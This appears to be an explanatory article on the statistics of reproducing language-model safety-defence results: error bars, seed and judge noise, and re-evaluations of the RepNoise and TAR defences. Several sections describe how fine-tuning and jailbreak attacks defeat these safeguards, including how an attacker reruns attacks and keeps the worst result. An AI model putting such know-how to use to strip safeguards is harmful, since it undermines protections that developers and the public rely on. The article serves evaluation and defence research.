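# Reproducing safety-defence results: repeated runs, checkpoint noise and misleading trends in sweeps

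## Defence results, runs and sources of noise

In language model safety, a defence is a change to a model or its surrounding system meant to stop harmful outputs. Researchers usually judge a defence by its attack success rate. They attack the model with a set of harmful test requests and report the share that drew a harmful answer, so a lower rate is safer. Suppose a defence lowers the rate from 60% to 10% (invented numbers). The same team could repeat the experiment and get 7% or 15%, so anyone relying on the 10% needs to know how much of the drop is due to the defence and how much is due to chance.

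Three kinds of defence matter here. The first is safety training, in which developers train a model further so that it declines harmful requests. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark for attacks and defences, lists several versions, including training on human preferences between answers and training on known attack prompts. The second is a filter, which checks prompts before they reach the model and leaves the model unchanged. One simple filter blocks statistically improbable prompts, because some automated attacks produce gibberish. The third protects models whose weights are public. Anyone can download such a model and fine-tune it (train it a little further) on harmful examples, which can undo its safety training. Some developers try to prevent this by modifying the weights so that such fine-tuning fails or becomes expensive.

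The sources of random variation in a result depend on the kind of defence. Results for safety training and for filters built on trained classifiers depend on a training run, while rule-based filters involve no training. With hardened weights, the attack is also a training run, so both the defence and the attack add random variation from training.

### From a checkpoint to a percentage

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, in many small steps. A checkpoint is a copy of those weights saved at one point in a training run, and every evaluation starts from one checkpoint. An attack then changes each harmful request to make a harmful answer more likely, for instance through automated search or rewriting by a second language model. The model under test answers, and a judge labels each answer harmful or harmless.

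The judge is a classifier or another language model, because human labelling costs too much at this scale. Automatic grading is now ordinary practice, and NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI measurement bodies, describes it, often done by a language model, as increasingly central to how organisations compare systems. Chao and colleagues write the success condition as JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True, where P is the attack prompt, LLM(P) is the model's answer and G is the harmful goal. Each request scores 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not, and the attack success rate is the average of these scores.

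A defence result is that average together with the conditions behind it: the checkpoint, the test prompts, the attack and its budget, and the judge. The budget is easy to overlook. If one try at a request succeeds 5% of the time, ten independent tries produce at least one success about 40% of the time, so a "one try" rate and a "best of ten" rate are different quantities. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ask researchers to distinguish the two, both for this reason and because every extra try gives the judge another chance to mislabel a harmless answer as harmful. They also want refusals of harmless requests reported alongside the attack success rate, which would be 0% for a useless model that refused everything.

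A run is one complete pass through the experiment, or through the part the text names (a training run, an attack run, an evaluation run). A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices. A training seed fixes the choices made in training, and an attack seed fixes those made in the attack. A sweep is a series of runs in which the experimenter changes one setting step by step, such as the share of safety examples in the training data. A point is the result measured at one value of that setting, and it often comes from a single run.

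### Where chance enters

The first source of noise is the training seed, which sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of any weights that do not come from an existing model. Training with two different seeds therefore produces two different models, even with the same recipe. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT, an early language model, that differ only in these two respects. They argued that a finding about one checkpoint may not hold for the procedure that produced it, and the same argument applies to defences.

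A training run also saves more than one checkpoint, and the attack success rate can vary between them. If a team measures several checkpoints and keeps the one with the lowest rate, some of that low rate is probably luck.

Many attacks search at random, so the attack seed also affects the results. *The Great Pretender* (2026) treats attack generation as a separate source of variation. *SALSA* (2026) describes an attack that draws prompts from a trained generator. The paper repeats the evaluation over five seeds with the generator unchanged, so the spread reflects variation in the draws but not in the generator's training.

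Sampling the answers also adds noise. A language model produces text by drawing each fragment from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable fragment. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) documents that above zero, the same prompt can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing evaluations, two measurements of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this noise, but Beyer and colleagues object that deployed chatbots do sample, so the result may describe a system nobody uses. Some defences add their own randomness at this stage. For example, one of the filters in *JailbreakBench* works on randomly altered copies of each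 prompt.

The judge can give different verdicts on the same borderline answer, particularly if it is a language model that samples its verdicts. It can also be wrong in the same way every time, which is bias rather than noise. For example, if 10% of answers are harmful and the judge flags 5% of harmless answers and misses 5% of harmful ones (invented numbers), the measured rate will centre on 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14%, and repetition will not correct it.

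Hardware adds a little more noise. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from run to run, which changes the rounding and occasionally changes a word in the output. Chao and colleagues consider this effect usually negligible for models run locally. Variation in hosted services is harder to assess, because a provider can run the model differently or patch it between two measurements, so the second run may test a different model under the same name.

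The last source of noise is the choice of test prompts. Beyer and colleagues put the usual size of a test set at 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and another team would have written different ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. A team cannot detect this noise by rerunning its experiment on the same prompts.

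A reported figure of 10% combines one draw from each source of noise, so the figure alone doesn't show how large any of them is. The individual labels behind it can be used to estimate some of the noise, and most published error bars are calculated from those labels.

### What an error bar on 10% covers

Suppose an attack succeeds on 10 of 100 prompts. Each success counts as 1 and each failure as 0, so the average is 0.10. The standard deviation is the typical distance of a single observation from the average. For ones and zeros with average p, it equals √(p(1 − p)), which here is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3.

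The standard error is the typical distance of the measured average from the rate that an endless supply of such prompts would give. To get it, divide the standard deviation by the square root of the number of prompts n:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.3/10 = 0.03

That is 3 percentage points. Halving the error takes four times as many prompts because of the square root, so 400 prompts at the same rate give an error of 1.5 points.

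A 95% confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The textbook version goes 1.96 standard errors either way, from 4.1% to 15.9%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against this version for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and defence research shows why. A good defence often scores 0 out of 100. The formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval of no width, as if 100 prompts had proved the model perfect. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which asks a slightly different question: for which true rates would the observed result lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed at that true rate? With z = 1.96 the answer is

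(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval for 10 in 100 is about 5.5% to 17.4%. For 0 in 100 it is 0% to about 3.7%, which is much more believable. In Python's SciPy library, `binomtest(10, 100).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` computes the first interval.

The "95%" means that if many teams each drew their own 100 prompts and used the same method to compute an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. People often read it as a 95% probability that this particular interval contains the true rate, but Bowyer and colleagues point out that this is a different claim.

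The interval covers both parts of the variance of the average that Miller distinguishes. One part comes from the choice of questions, since some are harder than others, and the other from chance in the answer to each chosen question. A single run cannot separate them. In an invented example, 10 of 100 prompts always succeed on model A and the other 90 never do, while every prompt succeeds on model B one time in ten. Each model can produce 10 successes in 100, with the same 3-point standard error. Rerunning the same prompts gives exactly 10% on model A, while the results on model B vary with a standard deviation of 3 points.

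The error bar therefore depends on what is being estimated. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes performance on the fixed list of questions from performance on all similar questions. For the fixed list, the ordinary standard error is too large, and model A's result has no uncertainty at all.

Changing the training seed can make a model safer or less safe on many prompts at once. This shared shift cannot be estimated from the variation among prompts in a single run, so the interval from 5.5% to 17.4% reflects uncertainty from the choice of prompts but not from retraining. A retrained model could score 22% even if nobody made a mistake.

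The interval also assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 100 prompts are 20 requests in five wordings each, and all five wordings of a request succeed or fail together, there are only 20 independent observations, and the standard error is √(0.09/20), or 6.7 points. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adjusts for groups of related questions.

| Source of chance | Does the 3-point standard error include it? |
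|---|---|
| Training seed and data order | No |
| Choice of checkpoint | No |
| Attack seed | Only the part that varies independently between prompts |
| Sampling of answers | Yes, if each prompt gets its own random draw |
| Judge | Random mislabelling yes, consistent error no |
| Hardware or hosted service | Small independent differences yes, a changed model no |
| Choice of test prompts | Yes, if the prompts are independent |

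The "± 3" in a reported "10% ± 3" could be a standard error over prompts, as here, or a standard deviation over several training runs, and these support different claims. Under the author checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), a paper should state which factors of variability an error bar captures and whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error.

### Three meanings of "does it reproduce?"

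People use the same words for three different questions.

The narrowest question about reproducibility is whether the same checkpoint gives the same result when someone measures it again. The evaluator keeps the weights fixed, reruns the attack, generates new answers and judges them again. If the results agree, the measurement is steady. This matters most to someone who plans to use that model.

A developer who wants to apply the defence to their own model needs to know whether training with the same recipe again gives a similar result. Testing this requires new training runs with new seeds, which take far more compute than measuring the released checkpoint again, but it evaluates the defence as a method. The two tests can easily give different results. Suppose a paper reports 10%, a second measurement of the released checkpoint gives 11%, and three retrainings give 9%, 19% and 24% (invented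 numbers). The paper measured its checkpoint correctly, but its recipe does not reliably produce models that good.

The broadest test of a claim is whether another team can reproduce it with its own code. Reruns of the same code repeat any mistake in it, such as a wrongly formatted prompt that weakens the attack, so their results can agree and still be wrong. But when independent versions disagree, the disagreement is harder to interpret because they differ in many ways at once.

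Official terms only partly match these questions. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, calls a result "reproduced" when an independent group obtains it with the original authors' artifacts, and "replicated" when the group builds its own artifacts independently. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that the two words had the opposite meanings until 2020, so the meaning of a badge depends on its date. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* uses "repeatability" for researchers repeating their own computation. These definitions depend on who does the work and whose materials they use. An outside team that obtains the same result has "reproduced" it in ACM's sense whether it measures a downloaded checkpoint or retrains the model from the authors' code, although only retraining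 tests the training recipe.

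## Rerunning an earlier result: what to keep fixed and what to vary

A rerun can start at any stage of a defence experiment (training, attack, answers or judging) and reuse the original material from earlier stages. Relabelling old answers may take minutes, while retraining a defence can take hours or days, so it makes sense to start with the last stage and work backwards. If a quick rerun doesn't reproduce the published figure, there is little point in starting a slower one until someone has found out why.

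| Step | Keep fixed | Repeat | What a mismatch points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rescore the stored answers | Checkpoint, attack, answers | Judging and counting | A different judge, grading prompt or way of counting |
| 2. Evaluate the released checkpoint again | Checkpoint, attack and attack seed | Answers and judging | Wrong weights, another prompt template, changed settings or software |
| 3. Repeat the attack with new seeds | Checkpoint and attack settings | Attack, answers and judging | A published figure that depended on one attack run |
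| 4. Retrain the defence | Training recipe and data | Everything | A recipe that is incomplete or sensitive to the training seed |

**Rescoring.** If the original team published its labels, the first check is to recalculate the attack success rate from them. This involves no chance, so the result should match the published rate to the last digit. If it doesn't, the two calculations may have used different denominators. Suppose the judge found 10 harmful answers among 100 but returned an unreadable verdict on 8 others. The rate is 10/100, or 10%, if those 8 are counted as harmless, and 10/92, or 10.9%, if they are left out.

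The evaluator can then run the judge again on the same answers and compare the labels one by one, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall percentage. If four of 100 labels change from harmful to harmless and four others change the opposite way, the harmful rate stays at 10% even though 8% of the labels have changed.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of several defences used together, gives an idea of how much change to expect. The researchers graded identical answers twice, and between 1% and 8% of the labels changed, depending on the safeguard. They also attacked the undefended model with three different seeds. They compared runs using the phi coefficient, a correlation between two lists of yes-or-no outcomes. It is 1 if exactly the same requests succeed both times and 0 if the overlap is no greater than chance. Phi averaged 0.93 between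 two gradings of the same answers and 0.62 between two attack runs. Most of the variation in that experiment came from the attack, so regrading alone would have missed it.

To evaluate the checkpoint again, the evaluator generates new answers from the published weights and keeps the attack the same. The evaluator reuses the stored attack prompts for a prompt-based attack, or repeats the fine-tuning with the same examples, order and seed for a fine-tuning attack. The result should then be close to the published figure, and the evaluator should decide before the rerun how large a difference to accept.

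It helps to run the undefended model through the same evaluation. Suppose a paper reports an attack success rate of 60% without the defence and 10% with it, and the rerun gives 35% and 6% (invented numbers). The rate fell by about 40% for both models, so the likelier explanation is a weaker attack or a more lenient judge. Someone who looked only at the defended model might conclude that the defence works slightly better than the paper claimed.

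Repeating the attack with new seeds shows how much the result depends on chance in the attack. If the new results vary widely around the published one, the published result was one sample from that range. If they agree to the last decimal, the defence may be very stable, or the seeds may have had no effect.

The original seed is the best choice for the first retraining run. If the result is far from the published one, the paper probably omits something, such as part of the data or the rule for choosing a checkpoint. If the original seed reproduces the result and new seeds don't, the description is adequate but the method depends on the choice of seed. Rounding differences between graphics processors make exact agreement unlikely even with the same seed.

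### What to record

These reruns are possible only if the original team recorded its conditions. The most useful record of the weights is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program such as `sha256sum` computes from a file. Changing a single byte changes the hash, so two teams can compare hashes to confirm that they tested the same weights. Using the same model name doesn't guarantee that the weights match. The equivalent record for the code is the identifier of its exact version, along with the versions of the software libraries.

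The record should also include the full prompt template, which is the fixed text and markers that surround each request. It should give the settings for generating answers, the judge's version and grading prompt, and every seed. If a hosted model is the judge or the model being tested, the record should include the dates of the runs, since the model may have changed since then. The team should keep the attack prompts, answers and labels so that researchers can rescore the answers later. These files contain harmful text, so a team may prefer to share them only with other researchers.

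### Two defences from 2024

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reran the tests of two then-new defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which they presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. Both defences protected small open-weight models that are now out of date (versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with 7 and 8 billion parameters), so the scores are no longer current. The case is still worth examining in detail because the researchers changed the conditions of the original tests in small steps.

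One defence, RepNoise (Representation Noising), trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful text resemble random noise. The other, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that those attacks fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR.

The RepNoise test used a classifier to score each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1 and reported the average. The TAR test measured accuracy on the biosecurity part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of specialist knowledge related to hazardous subjects. Random guessing among four options gives 25%, and the defence aims to keep the model near that level. Lower is safer on both measures, and neither is an attack success rate.

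Qi and colleagues took the released RepNoise checkpoint and attacked it using the original code, data and classifier. That code presented the fine-tuning examples in a fixed order and always generated the most probable text, so nothing in the attack was random. With this setup, they replicated the published results. Changing nothing else, they then shuffled the fine-tuning examples and repeated each attack with five seeds. The published figures were within the range of the new results, but at two of the three attack strengths, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

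TAR's results followed the same pattern. Qi and colleagues ran three attacks five times each on the released checkpoint. In the published figures, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised accuracy to about 45%. Those figures again fell within the range of the five runs, but the worst run of each attack raised accuracy from about 25% to over 60%, close to that of the original model without TAR.

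The choice of test questions cannot explain a gap of this size. Every run used the same 1,273 biosecurity questions, and the standard error at 25% is √(0.25 × 0.75/1273), or about 1.2 percentage points.

The published numbers reproduced, but the claims built on them did not. Each number accurately described the result of one attack. The claim was that the model would withstand that kind of attack, and a real attacker can shuffle the examples and try again. A reviewer who repeated only the original RepNoise run, in its fixed order, would have confirmed the number and missed the problem.

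TAR also shows why the weights and the prompt template belong in the record. The first released checkpoint scored near 25% on the standard form of the test, before any attack. When Qi and colleagues put the questions into the model's chat template, it replied in free text, so they had GPT-4o or human readers identify the option it chose. Measured this way, the same checkpoint scored above 45%. Its developers later found that the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities contained a lot of the material they wanted it to forget. They cleaned the data and released a second checkpoint, which did not show the jump, so a report on TAR could have contained either result depending on which checkpoint it used.

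The second checkpoint had a different problem. It often gave nonsensical answers to harmless biology questions, which a rerun that repeats only the safety measure would miss.

### The overridden seed

TAR's original tests missed the variation partly because of a software fault. The code specified random shuffling, but Qi and colleagues found that a later step in the data loader could restore the fixed order or replace the user's seed with a default. They avoided the problem by shuffling the data before passing it to the loader.

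Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the fault in a later version of their paper. A standard library's data loader had overridden the seeds that users set. This hid the variation and also made the test easier than its designers had intended. TAR runs attacks during training too, and with the default seed in force, the test attacks put the examples only in orders that the model had already trained against.

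To catch this fault before a long series of runs, the evaluator can print the identifiers of the first few training examples under two different seeds. If the lists match, the seed is not changing the order of the data, and five "independent" runs may be the same run repeated five times.

After correcting the fault, Tamirisa and colleagues ran one attack five times, for 1,000 training steps each, with different shuffling seeds. In all five runs, the loss (the error that fine-tuning tries to reduce) stayed on a high plateau for 500 steps, which means the attack made little progress. After that, the results varied from seed to seed.

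This partly reconciles the two papers. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that robustness at 1,000 steps depends on the seed, but maintain that it is consistent at 500 steps against nearly all the attacks they tried. The later version of their paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning, which fits the evidence much better than the claim of up to 5,000 steps that Qi and colleagues had quoted.

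The revised results are also averages over three runs of each attack with different seeds. Across 26 attacks, accuracy on the biosecurity test averaged 35.2%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. The defence helped on average, but these averages don't show how badly it did in the worst runs.

### RepNoise under different seeds

RepNoise's developers had themselves warned that stronger attacks could defeat the method, and in an appendix they described it as "quite sensitive" to the random seed. They reported these harmfulness scores for three seeds:

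| Attack | Seed 7 | Seed 17 | Seed 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Intermediate | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Strongest | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The undefended model scored 0.73 or 0.74 under the same attacks, so the defence had no visible effect in three of the nine cells. It's unclear from the appendix whether the seed controlled the attack or the training of the defence. It was probably the training, because the original attack code had no randomness. If so, the table is a small retraining experiment in which only one of three models withstood all three attacks.

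That model used seed 42, the default for the paper's experiments. The developers say they chose it at random, without optimising for it. There is no reason to doubt this, since a random choice among these three seeds would pick the one that worked a third of the time. But readers who saw only the main results could not have known that the other two seeds failed.

### Changing the training code

Qi and colleagues also repeated the attacks with different training code, replacing each team's own program with a widely used open-source one from Hugging Face. They kept the nominal attack settings the same, but the attack on RepNoise became stronger and more consistent, and it left the defended model as vulnerable as the undefended one. The attacks on TAR also became generally more stable.

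The change of training program may not explain the different result in the RepNoise comparison. The paper's main text describes it as the only difference, but the appendix lists others. The new code corrected a mistake in how the original code calculated the training loss. The new evaluation also sampled the answers instead of always taking the most probable text. RepNoise's developers had found that sampling made little difference, but they had checked this only where the defence was holding, so their result may not apply here. The experiment does show that a second implementation of the same attack can reverse the conclusion about a defence. Finding the cause would require making the changes one at a time.

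Qi and colleagues also found that about 75% of the items in the RepNoise test set appeared in the data used to train and attack the model. Rerunning the original code could not have exposed this fault, because every rerun with those files has the same overlap. Even perfectly consistent results would therefore provide little evidence of how the model handles new requests. They kept the overlap in their main comparison to stay close to the original, and ran an additional experiment with fully separate data.

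One recommendation is to use attack code that many people have already tested, since a faulty attack makes any defence look better. This is sensible for a final verdict, but when reproducing a result it is better to run the original code first. Otherwise, a disagreement could come from either the new code or an error in the original result.

### The average run and the worst run

When repeated attacks give different results, which result matters most depends on the risk being assessed. Qi and colleagues distinguish two risks. The average result is informative about the risk that ordinary users will accidentally damage the safeguards when they fine-tune a model for their own purposes. If the concern is a deliberate attacker, the worst result matters more, because the attacker can repeat the attack, test each resulting model and keep the most harmful one.

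If one attack run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, then the probability of at least one success in k runs is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attack succeeds with probability p = 0.3 on each run, and the runs are independent, an attacker who tries it five times has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, probability of succeeding at least once.

| Chance that one run succeeds | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 40 runs |
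|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.97 | over 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.87 |

The average success rate does not depend on the number of runs, but the expected maximum rises with every extra run, so a maximum means little unless the number of runs is also reported. If a defence fails in 5% of runs, a team that makes five runs will probably see no failure, while a team that makes 40 will probably see at least one. The two teams could publish opposite conclusions about the same checkpoint.

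By the same formula, a few failed attacks prove little. If the true chance of success were 45%, all five runs would still fail about 5% of the time, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Five failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 45% at the usual 95% level.

Averages can also mislead when an attack tends either to work fully or to fail. Suppose three runs against a model like TAR give accuracies of 27%, 28% and 65% (invented numbers). The average, 40%, suggests a partial recovery of the hazardous knowledge, which no run produced. Two attacks failed, and the third produced a model that an attacker could use. Listing all three results shows this and takes no more space than a mean and a standard deviation.

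The same thing can happen when a paper averages over different kinds of attack. Qi and colleagues point out that the original TAR evaluation averaged over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variants of the same fine-tuning on the same data. Only two used a type of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it updates only a small set of added weights. Both research teams found that this type got past the defence. If those two attacks reached 70% and the other 26 stayed at 25% (invented numbers), the average would be (2 × 70 + 26 × 25)/28, or about 28%. The defence would look nearly perfect, even though an attacker could defeat it by choosing one of those two attacks.

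Relying on the maximum also has a drawback, because it picks up measurement noise. Suppose the true rate is 10% in every run and each measurement has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the noise is roughly normal, the highest of five measurements will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations above the true value, so the "worst case" will come out near 13.5% even though no run was worse than the others. A good remedy is to keep the model or prompts from the worst run, generate new answers and judge those. If the high figure came from noise in the answers or the judging, it should fall. Noise of this size hardly matters for a jump from 25% to 60%, but it matters when a paper bases an argument on a difference of three or four points.

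Nobody can test every possible attack, so a worst-case claim needs a limit. Qi and colleagues compare setting this limit to certifying safes. A "TL-15" rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a defence could likewise state the type of attack, the computing budget and the number of attempts.

### What re-evaluations found in 2026

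Two later studies are consistent with TAR making many attacks harder without stopping a persistent attacker. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found TAR substantially more resistant than the undefended model, but attack success rates ranged from 9% to 62%, depending on the attack and the test set. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the most damaging version of each attack, with 40 trials per attack. All 21 models they tested, including the released TAR weights, reached a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two studies use different measures, so their figures are not directly comparable.

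RepNoise's results again depended on the seed in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), where its apparent lead over a rival method, BECON, held for only one of three seeds.

Single runs are still common in new work. *AnchorRep* (2026), which introduces a defence against attack prompts that transfer between models, reports its headline results from single runs with seed 42 and describes this as standard for large-scale evaluation. An appendix reports how the results vary over four seeds that select different subsets of the training data. The paper gives a running time of about 15 minutes per defended model on one graphics processor, so running time is not a strong argument against a few more runs, at least for defences of this size.

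## Measuring the noise when the model stays the same

A team can measure much of the noise in a defence result without training anything. If it keeps one checkpoint and repeats only the later stages, every change in the attack success rate comes from the measurement. The team can find out which stage causes the changes by repeating only the judge at first, then adding one stage at a time. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

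| What the team repeats | What it keeps | Standard deviation of the rate (points) | Variance | Variance added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging | Stored answers | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00, from the judge |
| Answers and judging | Stored attack prompts | 1.8 | 3.24 | 2.24, from sampling answers |
| Attack, answers and judging | Checkpoint and attack settings | 3.0 | 9.00 | 5.76, from the attack seed |
| The same, each time on a different day | Checkpoint and attack settings | 3.2 | 10.24 | 1.24, from serving conditions |

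Each row includes the noise of the rows above it, because a new attack also means new answers and new verdicts. The subtraction has to use variances, because the standard deviations of independent sources don't add. In this example, the attack accounts for 56% of the total variance. A perfect judge would reduce the overall standard deviation only from 3.2 to 3.0 points, so money spent on better judging would be mostly wasted.

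With only a few repeats per row, these differences are rough estimates. A later row can appear less noisy than an earlier one, which means the added noise was too small to detect.

### The variance of a rerun on the same prompts

The standard error of 3 points for 10 successes in 100 allows for the luck of which prompts ended up in the test. A rerun on the same prompts doesn't have that source of variation, so it needs a different formula. Let pᵢ be the chance that prompt i gets a harmful label in one run. If the labels vary independently, the variance of the attack success rate over n prompts is

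variance = (1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

A prompt adds the most variance between runs when it succeeds half the time, and none when it always or never succeeds. As an invented example, suppose that out of 100 prompts, 5 always succeed, 10 succeed with probability 0.3, 5 succeed with probability 0.4 and 80 never succeed. The expected success rate is 10%. The variance of the number of successes is 10 × 0.21 + 5 × 0.24 = 3.3, so the standard deviation of the rate is √3.3/100, or 1.8 percentage points. It would be 3 points if every prompt succeeded with probability 0.1.

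The usual binomial variance is p̄(1 − p̄)/n, where p̄ is the average of the pᵢ. Writing s² for the variance of the pᵢ across prompts, the average of pᵢ² equals p̄² + s², and therefore

(1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = p̄(1 − p̄)/n − s²/n

Since s² cannot be negative, the noise of a rerun on fixed prompts is at most the binomial value. The two are equal only if every prompt has the same chance of success.

The pᵢ are unknown, but two runs are enough to estimate the noise. Their labels for prompt i differ with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If d labels differ between the runs, d/2 estimates Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the run-to-run standard deviation is about √(d/2)/n. For example, if 8 labels out of 100 differ, the standard deviation is about √4/100, or 2 percentage points. With R runs, of which h gave prompt i a harmful label, h(R − h)/(R(R − 1)) estimates pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

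This estimate is steadier than one based on a few overall rates, but it assumes that the prompts vary independently. If something shifts many prompts at once, such as a change in the serving software, the overall rates will vary more than the formula predicts, so it is worth computing both estimates.

In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) propose Circuit-Based Safety Editing (CBSE), a defence that amplifies the parts of a model that detect harmful requests and produce refusals. They evaluated the original and edited versions of six models on 100 attack prompts, using five generation seeds for each version. For Mistral, one of the six, the attack success rate was 55.2% before the edit (standard deviation 4.8 points) and 5.0% after it (0.6 points). The binomial formula would give standard deviations of 5.0 and 2.2 points.

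Apart from rounding, none of the twelve standard deviations exceeds its binomial value, which is what the formula predicts. A standard deviation from five runs is uncertain by about a third, so each comparison is rough, but generation noise cannot explain a drop of 50 points.

### Regrading the same answers

Measuring judge noise takes little work. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a study of models that tell users what they want to hear, had a judge score 30 stored answers five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of an answer's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0 and 1.01 at temperature 1. The average scores ranked the answers about equally well at all three temperatures, so averaging five scores cancelled out much of the noise.

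Judge noise can come from a setting left at its default. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool called its judge without specifying a temperature, so the provider used its default of 1.0. The verdicts on borderline answers switched between pass and fail across identical runs, and for some answers the disagreement reached about 50% over 20 runs.

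Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the judge take the most probable word each time, reduced the problem but did not remove it. In Tamba's test, the verdict still changed on one or two of the seven borderline items. Since these items were borderline, the result doesn't show how often verdicts on ordinary items would change. Tamba also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer accept a temperature setting, so this remedy is unavailable for some newer judges.

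*The Instability of Safety* also left one judge at the default temperature of 1.0 and then checked how much this mattered. The check used prompts for which a model had given exactly the same answer five times, so any difference in the labels had to come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and to 9 of 154, almost 6%, for Qwen 2.5 7B. The same judge with the same settings was much noisier on Qwen's answers than on Llama's, so a noise figure from one defence may not apply to another.

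How much temperature zero helps also depends on the judge:

- In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it reduced the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.
- *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three judges score 15 law exam answers with three seeds at temperature zero. Claude 4.6 Opus was almost perfectly consistent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro were not.
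- Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, used two safety classifiers as judges. At temperature zero, ten repeated evaluations gave exactly the same attack success rate in every configuration.

If the judge remains noisy, a team can collect several verdicts per answer, but how much this reduces the noise depends on how the team combines them. Suppose a judge calls a borderline answer harmful 30% of the time. A single verdict then has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A majority vote of five returns "harmful" about 16% of the time, which gives a variance of 0.14. Recording the share of harmful verdicts instead reduces the variance to 0.21/5, or 0.04. For an answer that the judge calls harmful half the time, a majority vote doesn't reduce the variance.

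Requiring every verdict to be harmful changes what is measured. If a judge flags an answer 90% of the time, the chance of ten harmful verdicts in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Monteuuis and colleagues used this rule to find attacks that succeed consistently. One multi-turn attack had a success rate of 86% under the ten-verdict rule with the judge at temperature 0, and 32% with the judge at temperature 1. The rule makes sense for comparing attacks, but in a defence test it would make the defence look safer just because the judge was noisy.

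Regrading cannot reveal a judge's consistent errors, but a human check can. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected five verdicts from the judge on each distinct answer. One of the two researchers then labelled a sample of the answers without seeing the verdicts. When the judge's verdicts were split, the human label matched the majority no more often than chance. When all five verdicts agreed, the human label differed from them on 17 of 80 answers.

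### New answers to the same prompts

The main experiment in *The Instability of Safety* used harmful requests without an attack. Larsen put 876 of them to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five seeds each, so every model answered every request 20 times. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label.

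The figure of up to 28% overstates how many labels would change in a rerun. Many of the changes were between refusal and partial answer. Across the four models, an average of 24.9% of requests had mixed labels when three labels were used. With two labels, the average was 17.8% if partial answers counted as harmful and 11.4% if they counted as refusals. The main figure also pools four temperatures. Over five seeds at a single temperature, the three-label share was between 5% and 12% at temperature 0 and between 13% and 24% at temperature 1.

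The number of answers matters even more, because one unusual answer in 20 puts a request in the "flipped" group. If a request has a 5% chance of a harmful answer, there is a 64% chance of seeing both kinds of answer in 20 tries, but only a 9.5% chance (2 × 0.05 × 0.95) that two single runs disagree. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of repeats, and the variance formula requires the counts for each request.

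Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and requests about self-harm were the most stable. Two test sets can therefore have the same attack success rate but very different amounts of noise, depending on how many borderline requests they contain.

### New attacks on the same checkpoint

Alotaibi and Ahmed's phi coefficients from the previous section, 0.93 (0.926 before rounding) between two gradings and 0.62 between attack runs, are easier to interpret as changed labels. If two runs have the same success rate p̄ and a correlation φ, the share of labels that differ is

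2p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − φ)

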